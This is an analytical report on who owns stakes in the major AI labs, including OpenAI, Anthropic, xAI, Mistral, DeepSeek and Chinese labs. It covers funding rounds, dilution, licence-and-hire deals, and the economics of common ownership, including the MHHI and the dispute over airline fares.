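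Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it paid $10 billion in the placement. Cape Fear Advisors infers that this was the same money, though the prospectus does not link the two. If the inference is right, $22.5 billion of the placement had already been promised, and at most $3.5 billion was new.

Nvidia's stake in Anthropic also depends on when it paid. Siegler put the stake at 2.6%, assuming that Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares in early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. The same amount bought 0.91% in November. If Nvidia waited until then, its stake is nearly two thirds smaller than it could have been. If it had already paid and the placement was a second $10 billion, it owns more than the table shows. Two days before the IPO, Nvidia told investors that it had $20 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in other companies, but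 it didn't say whether this included Anthropic's $10 billion.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. It pledged up to $5 billion in November 2025 and paid $1 billion in the placement, but it may already have paid the full amount. In the year to June 2026, one category in Microsoft's accounts, for shareholdings in companies without a public share price, rose from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion. An investment in Anthropic would normally fall into this category, but so would many others. The stake is small either way, since even $5 billion invested at the $380 billion valuation would have bought only 1.3%.

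Such small stakes give chip and memory companies little added influence over Anthropic. TSMC's 0.05% is worth $500 million, far less than Anthropic spends on computing. The placement matters more because it shows how many of Anthropic's suppliers now gain when its shares rise. They include Broadcom, TSMC and Micron, one of three makers of the fast memory that accelerators need.

### SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia at OpenAI

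After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, according to its announcement, which invest24 reproduces. That valued OpenAI at about $500 billion.

Investors have since paid far more for much less of OpenAI. Its 2026 funding round raised commitments of about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, which together made up 90% of the total. Microsoft's $11.9 billion is less than a quarter of Amazon's commitment, but its stake is about five times as large.

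SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI before the round. It paid its $30 billion in three equal installments, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, which brought its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. The new money accounts for about 3.5 percentage points of that stake. SoftBank raised the last $10 billion by selling bonds in September. It will owe interest on that debt whether or not OpenAI's value rises, so part of the risk of OpenAI's growth now depends on whether SoftBank can pay its lenders.

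When OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, Amazon was to pay $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion if OpenAI met conditions that neither company disclosed. According to press reports that Siegler cites, these might have included an IPO or the development of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed its shares, so either OpenAI could meet the conditions without an IPO or Amazon relaxed them.

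At the round's valuation, Amazon's $50 billion should have bought 5.9% of OpenAI, but the Financial Times put the stake at roughly 5%. Amazon may have paid a higher price for some of its shares, or the newspaper may have used a larger total share count. Neither figure comes from a filing, so the stake can only be estimated at 5% to 6%.

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data-centre systems built on Nvidia's chips. Siegler estimates that the full sum might have bought up to 15% of OpenAI. In the 2026 round Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of shares, or about 3.5% of the company, and it had paid in full by the start of October. Nvidia also invested in 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, but according to early reports it put in only about $100 million, which would have bought less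 than 0.1%.

These two investments show why it is hard to predict how much of an announced sum a company will invest. Amazon invested the full amount it had promised within about five months, although part of it was conditional. Nvidia invested $30 billion, which was less than a third of the amount in its letter but still one of the largest investments any company has made in an AI lab.

### What the new money did to earlier owners

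A funding round dilutes an owner who buys none of the new shares as follows:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − money raised ÷ value of the company after the round)

OpenAI's 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so new investors bought about 14.3% of the company. An owner with 27% before the round who did not take part would have about 23.1% afterwards (27 × 0.857). Siegler did a similar calculation in March and put Microsoft's stake at 23%.

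According to its filings, Microsoft's stake has declined more slowly. It was 27% at the October 2025 reorganisation, and would have been 32.5% without the funding rounds that preceded it. It was still about 27% on 31 March 2026, according to the quarterly report that bubbles.town discusses, and about 25% three months later. The decline was probably gradual because investors paid in instalments and received their shares as they paid. At least $30 billion of the $122 billion arrived after June, from SoftBank and Nvidia, so Microsoft probably owns between 23% and 24% now.

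Microsoft owns a smaller part of OpenAI than it did, but dilution hasn't made it poorer, because new investors paid much more per share than Microsoft had and left OpenAI with far more money. Microsoft's accounts reflect this through an unusual method, which records a profit or loss according to how much Microsoft would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value. Microsoft reported a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, mainly because of the reorganisation, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before.

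The OpenAI Foundation's stake should have shrunk in the same proportion, from 26% to about 22%, unless it received more shares. Its rights to further shares could offset some of this dilution. The dilution reduces its future income but not its control over the board.

OpenAI's next round would dilute existing stakes much less. As of 1 December it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after too few investors showed interest in the $30 billion it had sought in September at $1.4 trillion or more. If it raises the full $20 billion at that price, the new investors will own about 1.6% of the company, and a 24% stake will shrink to 23.6%.

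## Who holds stakes in the other labs

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a cloud company as their largest or second-largest shareholder. Most of their American and European challengers have no cloud company among their main owners. Nvidia has invested in nearly all of these labs, usually taking a small stake, and the rest of the money comes from venture capital firms, industrial companies and governments. China's labs are more like OpenAI and Anthropic, because Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of the country's largest clouds, have invested in most of them.

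Few of these labs disclose their ownership. A funding announcement normally lists the investors and the total they paid, but not how much each one paid. Outsiders can therefore often tell who owns shares in a lab, but not how many each owns.

### xAI and Google's stake in SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. His rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 by exchanging xAI shares for its own. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company, which earns money from rockets and satellite internet as well as AI. Those owners included Nvidia, AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco, the asset manager Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

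Google also holds a stake in SpaceX, in which it invested $900 million in 2015, eight years before xAI existed. It held 551.2 million shares on 30 June 2026, shortly after SpaceX's IPO, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026). They were worth $94.2 billion at that day's price. Mullick (2026), in *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*, puts the stake at roughly 5%. Most of the shares were under a lock-up at the time, as Dina (2026) reported in *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*.

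Google held 555 million SpaceX shares at the end of September, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). All the holdings in Alphabet's third-quarter 13F filing, including SpaceX, were worth $88.3 billion. The SpaceX stake had therefore lost value even though Google held slightly more shares, and SpaceX's share price must have fallen by at least 6% over the quarter.

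Google owns part of SpaceX, which trains Grok, a direct competitor of Gemini, though Google never decided to invest in a rival lab. Its stake is worth more than half as much as its holding in Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX. The stake gives Google very little influence because Musk holds about 80% of SpaceX's votes, according to Dexter (2026), in *Alphabet — материнская компания Google — является крупнейшим инвестором SpaceX*.

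### Mistral

The French lab Mistral, founded in 2023, lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money, so the investors received at most about 14% of the company. Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips and manufactures processors for other companies, led the round. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names 22 other investors but does not give the amount each investor contributed.

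ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that chip factories need, holds the largest stake that Mistral is known to have sold to a technology company. It paid €1.3 billion for about 11% in September 2025. ASML bought more shares in the 2026 round, which would otherwise have diluted its stake to about 9.4%, so it probably still owns around a tenth.

Nvidia invested in Mistral again in 2026. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA and ASML Back Mistral’s €3 Billion Round* points out that the two chip-industry investors should expect to profit in different ways. Nvidia sells the accelerators that Mistral uses, so it can earn money from the lab's growth even if the shares do badly. ASML sells its machines to chip factories rather than to Mistral, and is itself a Mistral customer.

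Governments also invested in Mistral's €3bn round. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages, co-led it. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's. The French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also bought shares.

Mistral named no American hyperscaler as an investor in the round. Microsoft had invested €15 million in the lab in 2024, enough to buy less than 0.3% of it at the price of Mistral's next round. Part of the reason is that Mistral markets itself to companies and governments that want to avoid depending on a single supplier, and a large stake held by Microsoft or Google would make that pitch less convincing. But Mistral still needs Nvidia's chips for the data centres it is building.

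### Cohere and three younger labs

Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells models to businesses, raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led the round, and Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce took part. Oracle, which runs a smaller cloud than the three hyperscalers, had invested in 2023. The Canadian government agreed in 2024 to spend up to C$240 million on computing capacity for Cohere.

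Three of the other challengers were less than two years old when they raised $2 billion each in 2025.

- **Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started this lab in 2024, and it had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. The venture capital firm Greenoaks led the round, and Google and Nvidia reportedly joined it. Google had also agreed to supply the lab with its TPU accelerators, so it was both shareholder and supplier, as it is at Anthropic.
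- **Thinking Machines Lab.** Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised the money in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, with Nvidia, AMD and Cisco among the other investors.
- **Reflection AI.** Two former DeepMind researchers run this lab, which plans to publish the weights of its models. Nvidia led its round in October 2025, at a valuation of $8 billion. The investors together bought about a quarter of the company.

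These lists are more than a year old. They are good evidence of who owned shares at the time, but later funding rounds may have brought in new shareholders.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, had no outside shareholders until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it through High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. DeepSeek then raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang personally contributed about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

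DeepSeek's second round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion), according to press reports. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums, but Chinese company records show that 31 investors joined in November. The two rounds together raised about $23 billion, less than Anthropic's seven suppliers paid for shares in its private placement the same month.

The records make it possible to estimate what Tencent owns. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* gives its contribution as about 9.6%, but that is a percentage of the money in an investment vehicle, not of DeepSeek. The vehicle owns 17.265% of the lab:

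9.565% × 17.265% = 1.65%

If DeepSeek's reported first-round valuation of around 330 billion yuan is right, Tencent's 10 billion yuan in that round bought about 3% of the company, which the second round diluted to about 2.5%. Tencent therefore owns roughly 4% of DeepSeek. The same calculation puts CATL's stake at a little under 3%.

Neither company can vote those shares. The vehicle is a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners only supply money. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, a company that holds 0.0001% of the partnership. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* that the same company is also general partner of the vehicle for the first round. Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67.4% of DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). As founder, Liang also controls the votes on the investors' shares, which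 brings the total voting share above that figure. Anthropic's founders get a similar result from special classes of share.

State-owned investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round and 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. They included the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the broker CITIC Securities, which is also preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing. Together, the state-owned investors put in about 28.5 billion yuan for less than 5% of the lab.

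China's national AI fund is the exception to the rule that investors have no votes. It bought its first shares directly in DeepSeek and owned about 0.28% after the first round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). It reportedly invested another billion yuan in the second round. That would have bought 0.16%, almost exactly the part of DeepSeek's newly issued capital that the investors' vehicle did not take. The fund probably owns about 0.4% now, far too little to affect a vote, though the Chinese government has other ways to influence a company.

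Chip companies also joined the second round, including the memory maker CXMT and the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC. According to 智东西, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, and reported owning about 36% of it in its accounts for the year to March 2024. That was a larger stake than any hyperscaler now has in OpenAI or Anthropic. Tencent also invested in Moonshot later in 2024.

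Alibaba's percentage has probably fallen since then, because Moonshot has raised money several times. Its June 2026 fundraising was its third round in six months (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). In July it raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Moonshot was already looking for investors at a $50 billion valuation and planning to list in Hong Kong.

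Alibaba and Tencent had each invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax by the time the two labs listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba was MiniMax's largest outside shareholder. Zhipu had also taken money from investment companies owned by several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Dina puts Zhipu's value in June 2026 at $80 billion, more than twice Moonshot's value in July.

Tencent has therefore invested in all four Chinese labs, and Alibaba in three. Until June 2026, DeepSeek was the only one of the four without money from Tencent, Alibaba or the state. Alibaba and Tencent also train their own models, Qwen and Hunyuan, so they compete with labs they have invested in, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic.

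### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large company can get a lab's technology without buying shares in the lab. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired a lab's leaders and paid the lab for a licence to its technology.

These deals work in roughly the same way. The large company offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants, and pays the lab for a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the lab free to use or license the same technology elsewhere. The lab passes much of the payment on to its investors, who get some or all of their money back, as they would in a sale. The rest of the lab continues under new managers, usually with a less ambitious business. No shares change hands, so the deals do not look like mergers on paper, but competition authorities have examined several of them.

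| Large company | Lab | Date | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | March 2024 | About $650m | Two of the three co-founders and most of the staff |
| Amazon | Adept | June 2024 | About $330m | The chief executive and about two thirds of the staff |
| Google | Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7bn | Both co-founders and about 30 researchers |

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from a group that included Microsoft and Nvidia. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, later left to run Microsoft's consumer AI division, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for its promise not to sue over the hiring. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection who did not move with Suleyman, was also a director of Microsoft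 and had left OpenAI's board the year before the deal.

Some investors did better from the payments than others. Character.AI's investors reportedly received about two and a half times what their shares were valued at in 2023. Adept, which was building software to operate other programs on a user's behalf, had raised more than $400 million, which was more than Amazon's fee. Its investors reportedly got back roughly what they had paid after Adept added some of its remaining cash. Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in Adept, but their stakes did not stop Amazon from hiring most of its staff.

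Siegler calls the big companies' minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic hedges on their own AI work, and a hedge works only if the other lab keeps competing. In a licence-and-hire deal, by contrast, the company hires the lab's leaders, which strengthens its own models and weakens or removes a competitor. The former head of Inflection built up the division that trains Microsoft's MAI models. Adept's chief executive set up an Amazon lab that worked on Nova, and Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

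This kind of consolidation is easy to miss because the labs still exist as companies. Cen and colleagues still list Inflection and Adept as major model providers, more than two years after the deals. But their map records staff moves between companies as a separate type of link, alongside money, chips and models, so it is better for finding such deals than a list of shareholders.

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion, valuing the company at about $29 billion. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI research. Scale sells labelled training data, which workers produce by writing and grading examples for a model to learn from.

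Scale's other customers included Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, and both reportedly cut back their work with Scale soon after Meta bought its stake. A company that orders training data shows its supplier which skills it is trying to teach its models, so it has good reason to leave when a rival buys half of that supplier, even if the stake carries no votes. The price Meta paid partly depended on customers who now had a reason to leave.

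### Chip makers, clouds and independence

The next table shows which chip and cloud companies have invested in each challenger, however small their stake. The date is that of the latest investor list or filing used above.

| Lab | Date | Chip industry | Cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Sept 2026 | Nvidia, AMD | Google |
| Mistral | Sept 2026 | Samsung, ASML, Nvidia | Microsoft |
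| Cohere | Aug 2025 | Nvidia, AMD | Oracle |
| Safe Superintelligence | Apr 2025 | Nvidia | Google |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | Nvidia, AMD | None known |
| Reflection AI | Oct 2025 | Nvidia | None known |
| DeepSeek | Nov 2026 | CXMT, SMIC, GigaDevice | Tencent, China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Moonshot | July 2026 | None known | Alibaba, Tencent |
| Zhipu | Jan 2026 | None known | Alibaba, Tencent |
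| MiniMax | Jan 2026 | None known | Alibaba, Tencent |

Nvidia has invested in all six of the American, Canadian and European labs in the table, as well as in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon is not in the table. Google is listed beside xAI only because of its link to SpaceX, and Microsoft's investment in Mistral was only €15 million. Chip makers therefore invest in the challengers more often than cloud companies do, but cloud companies own far more of the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic are both larger than any stake a chip company is known to hold in a lab.

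One likely reason is that a hyperscaler that invests in OpenAI or Anthropic can expect the lab to spend tens of billions of dollars on its cloud, which a lab as small as Cohere can't offer. Nvidia earns money whichever lab does well and whichever cloud the lab rents from, so it has a reason to make many small investments. Some challengers may also prefer investors who don't sell a competing model, as Mistral's pitch to its customers suggests.

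In China, cloud companies are the dominant investors in AI labs, and US export restrictions are an obvious reason Nvidia is absent. A Chinese lab that can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips is of little use to the company as a customer.

A challenger can come close to the leading labs without a cloud company or chip maker as a shareholder. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on High-Flyer's money alone. But few founders could repeat this, because Liang had a profitable hedge fund and had bought Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. When DeepSeek needed more computing capacity, it raised money from 31 outside investors within a few months of its first round.

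xAI is the best example of a lab that grew very large without a hyperscaler behind it. It built its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, with money from funds, sovereign investors and Musk's other companies. It needed tens of billions of dollars to do that, and most of the accelerators came from Nvidia. Mistral has also managed without a significant cloud investor, but at €21 billion its valuation is only about 2% of Anthropic's.

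Labs depend on Nvidia much more as a supplier than as a shareholder. Moonshot has no known investment from a chip maker, yet its K3 model approached the performance of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. A White House official then accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

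## Investors that own parts of several rival labs

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD each own shares in at least two rival labs. Economists call this common ownership, and some have argued since the 1980s that it gives companies that share an owner less reason to compete. SoftBank has invested more in OpenAI than any of the five has, but has no known stake in a second large lab.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (through SpaceX) | Other labs | Its own models |
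|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.6% | None known | None known | Nova |
| Microsoft | About 25% | 0.09% to 1.3% | None known | Mistral, under 0.3% | MAI |
| Google | None known | 13.4% | About 5% | Safe Superintelligence, size unknown | Gemini |
| Nvidia | 3.5% to 4% | 0.9% | Size unknown | Mistral, Cohere, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI; sizes unknown | Nemotron |
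| AMD | None known | 0.23% | Size unknown | Cohere, Thinking Machines Lab; sizes unknown | Small research models |
| SoftBank | About 13% | None known | None known | None known | Sarashina, for Japanese |

The OpenAI percentages date from between March and November 2026, the Anthropic ones from 19 November, and Google's SpaceX stake from June.

Amazon is the only company known to own 5% or more of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a customer worth a dollar of profit to either lab switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon loses 14.6 cents on its Anthropic shares and gains about 5 cents on its OpenAI shares. Amazon would still prefer Anthropic to keep the customer, but it loses about a third less than it would without the OpenAI shares.

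Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that it may not be able to foresee or limit the resulting conflicts, and that the three companies could learn things about its business that help them build competing models. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

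### When a competitor owns part of a lab

Suppose Google raises the price of a Gemini subscription and some customers leave. Google loses its margin on each of them, meaning what the customer paid minus the cost of serving that customer. But some of them will sign up for Claude, which raises Anthropic's profit, and Google owns part of Anthropic. The amount Google gets back is:

money returned per lost customer = stake × diversion ratio × rival's margin

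The diversion ratio is the fraction of lost customers who go to that particular rival.

If Google loses 100 customers on whom it earned $10 a month each, and 30 of them move to Anthropic, which earns the same on each, Google loses $1,000 a month and Anthropic gains $300. Google's 13.4% share of that gain is about $40, or 4% of what it lost. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would get back the $300, or 30%. The stake therefore gives Google a reason to raise its prices, but that reason is only about 13% as strong as it would be after a merger.

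Each Gemini customer Google keeps now costs it an average of 40 cents a month in profit it would otherwise have made through Anthropic. A company with a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any cost increase, so Google would charge about 20 cents more, or 1% of a $20 subscription. After a full merger, the same calculation gives an increase of $1.50, or 7.5%. These rough estimates leave out how other labs would respond and rely on an assumed 30% diversion ratio.

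A merger with Google would also change Anthropic's behaviour, because its managers would start to consider the profit Google makes on customers who leave Claude for Gemini. Google's stake doesn't have this effect, since Anthropic owns no part of Google.

Google's nonvoting shares in Anthropic are enough to create this incentive, because Google sets Gemini's prices itself and needs only a share of Anthropic's profits to benefit. Since only the profit share matters, the right percentage for Amazon is probably the 23.6% it would own after converting all its notes. Under the same assumptions, that stake would return about 7% of the lost margin, and Microsoft's 25% of OpenAI returns 7.5%.

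These percentages assume that both companies earn the same margin. If Google earned only $5 a month on each Gemini customer while Anthropic earned $10, the same 40 cents would be 8% of the profit Google lost. A company that sells its own model close to cost to win customers therefore has more reason to take its stake into account.

Google may not take this incentive into account when it sets prices. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the IPO price, and Amazon reported $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Senior executives can hardly overlook sums this large. But the people who set a model's price are more likely to have targets for that model's sales, and in a large company an incentive worth 4% of a margin could easily fail to reach them.

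### When one investor owns parts of two labs

Amazon can set the price of Nova, but not of Claude or ChatGPT. Its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI can affect competition between those two products only if the people who run either lab take Amazon's interests into account.

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, provided the standard way to calculate this. They give each investor two weights for every company. The ownership weight, β, is the fraction of the company's profit that the investor receives. The control weight, γ, is how much the company's managers care about that investor's returns. Salop and O'Brien then assume that managers maximise the sum of their owners' returns, including those from other companies, with each owner's returns weighted by γ.

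With some algebra, this means that the managers of company *j* treat a dollar of profit at its rival *k* as worth *C* dollars of their own:

C(j,k) = Σ γ(i,j) β(i,k) ÷ Σ γ(i,j) β(i,j)

Both sums run over all the investors *i*. The top line measures how much the influential owners of company *j* gain when the rival earns more, and the bottom line measures how much they gain when company *j* does. Economists call the result a profit weight. A weight of 0 means that managers ignore the rival's profit, as in an ordinary model of competition, and a weight of 1 means that they care about it as much as their own company's, as they would after a merger.

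The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or MHHI, adds the profit weights to the ordinary index of concentration:

MHHI = HHI + the sum of C(j,k) × s(j) × s(k) over every ordered pair of companies

Here s(j) and s(k) are market shares in per cent. In the earlier example, the firm with 50% of a market buys a fifth of the firm with 30%. If the stake is silent, the buyer puts a weight of 0.2 on its rival's profit, and the rival puts no weight on the buyer's. The modified index is therefore 4,100, which is 0.2 × 50 × 30 = 300 points above the ordinary index of 3,800. A merger of the two firms would add 3,000 points.

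The calculation is fairly uncontroversial when a company owns part of a rival, since the company controls itself, but for an outside investor it depends on the control weights, which nobody can observe.

Suppose one investor owns 14.6% of lab A and 5% of lab B, as Amazon does with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that thousands of people with tiny holdings own the rest of both. Most empirical studies assume that control is proportional to shares. On that assumption, the small owners drop out of the sums, because squaring a tiny holding leaves almost nothing. What remains for lab A is:

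(0.146 × 0.05) ÷ (0.146 × 0.146) = 0.34

Lab A's managers would treat a dollar earned by lab B as worth 34 cents of their own profit. For lab B, the result is 0.146 ÷ 0.05, or about 2.9. Its managers would give up to $2.90 of lab B's profit to raise lab A's by a dollar, even though people who own none of lab A hold most of the other 95% of lab B.

No sensible board would do this. In the United States it would probably also be illegal because, as *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) points out, directors of a Delaware corporation have duties to the company and its minority shareholders. The absurd result comes from the assumption about control. When every other owner is tiny, the formula in effect gives full control to the one larger investor, however small its stake. Holdings of 1.46% and 0.5% would produce the same two weights.

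Other assumptions give very different answers. The table shows some of them and how many points the overlap would add to the index if each lab had 30% of the market.

| Who influences the managers | Weight of B's profit for lab A | Weight of A's profit for lab B | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, in proportion to shares; no other large owner | 0.34 | 2.92 | 2,936 |
| The same, but another investor owns 25% of lab B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 409 |
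| Shared investor 10%; founders or foundation 90% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 90 |
| Shared investor has no votes and no influence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full merger, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 1,800 |

In the first row, an investor with less than 15% of either lab does more damage to competition than a merger between them. If lab B has a single large owner with no stake in lab A, most of the effect disappears. The 10% row is closer to the real labs. In that row, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation are assumed to have nine tenths of the influence over their own labs and no stake in the other lab. The founders own 12.7% of Anthropic, and the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI in October 2025. The 10% left for Amazon is a guess at how much influence a large supplier and shareholder might have without votes.

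Ederer and Tecu similarly point out in *Common Ownership* (2025), a review for competition lawyers, that an investor with 49% of a company may control it or have no power at all, depending on whether somebody else owns the other 51%. Anthropic's outside investors are in the second situation, because its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. Even O'Brien, who helped devise the formula, later wrote in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control.

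The formula is still useful for working out how much influence an investor would need before the overlap mattered, but much less useful as a measurement. The MHHI also has a clear economic meaning only in a model where companies choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. That model may suit labs better than most software companies, because labs have to reserve computing capacity years in advance.

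### The dispute over airline fares

Most of the debate about whether common ownership raises prices concerns American airlines. Each route is roughly its own market, and the government publishes fares and passenger numbers, so researchers can compare thousands of markets over many years. Large fund managers such as BlackRock also own shares in most of the airlines.

*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) calculated the modified index for each route and looked at how fares changed when it changed. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a lot for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, as one would expect from weaker competition. If investors had simply bought into airlines whose routes were becoming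 more popular, passenger numbers should have risen.

Because fares might have affected ownership, Azar and colleagues also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so the deal probably had nothing to do with expected fares. It increased common ownership much more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on the routes with larger increases. This test implied that common ownership made fares 10% to 12% higher in total, and that the purchase itself added about half a per cent. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2018 as *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*.

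Azar and colleagues argue that a fund manager could affect the price of a flight from Atlanta to Boston without telling an airline anything. They argue that airline managers find competing hard unpleasant, and that an owner with shares in only one airline would push them to do it, while a fund with shares in all of them has no reason to.

Kennedy and colleagues rebuilt the same dataset and found no effect. Their main objection is that the modified index contains market shares as well as ownership. An airline that cuts its fares gains market share, which changes the index, so fares and the index affect each other and a correlation between them is hard to interpret. When they replaced the index with the profit weights, they found either no relationship with fares or a negative one. They then built a full model of the industry, with a single number for how much influence the common owners had.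 Their estimates ruled out influence in proportion to votes but did not rule out zero influence. The Investment Company Institute, the trade body of the American fund industry, paid for the work, though Kennedy and colleagues say it had no input into the analysis.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership* that the model's estimates were too noisy to rule out a positive effect. They cited Park and Seo, who later built a model using more of the data and more standard methods and found that common ownership did raise fares.

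*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) also challenged the link between common ownership and fares. Dennis and colleagues held each airline's market share at its level in one quarter and let only ownership change. The link disappeared, and they concluded that it had come from market shares.

The reply, *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022), identified a mistake in how Dennis and colleagues froze market shares. When an airline left a route, they set its share to zero but did not raise the other airlines' shares. If two airlines had split a route evenly and one left, the "frozen" shares would add up to only 50%. Their measure of common ownership therefore fell whenever an airline left, even if no stock had changed hands. When Azar and colleagues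 counted only airlines present in two successive quarters, the link with fares reappeared.

Azar and colleagues' corrected estimates are larger than their original ones. Ederer and Tecu report that common ownership added about 2,000 points to the index on the average route in 2014. At that level, the new estimates imply fares roughly 5% to 7% higher. But Azar and colleagues do not claim that these particular results prove cause and effect, since investors still choose which airlines to own.

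One smaller disagreement, over how to treat bankruptcy, matters more for AI labs than it did for airlines. Shareholders lose formal control of a bankrupt company. The estimated effect of common ownership on fares gets stronger if researchers leave out bankruptcy periods, but it is no longer statistically significant if they include them and set shareholders' control to zero. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, defends leaving them out because control passes to lenders, which may well include some of the institutions that held shares. This would also be relevant to a company such as Amazon, which both lends to Anthropic and owns shares in it.

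The other dispute is over whether to treat shares that investors reported as non-voting as though they carried votes. Dennis and colleagues found that the effect lost its statistical significance when they did. Tecu replied that there is no reason to overwrite the official data. If Tecu is right, the airline evidence is mainly about owners who can vote, unlike Amazon and Google, which can't vote their shares in Anthropic.

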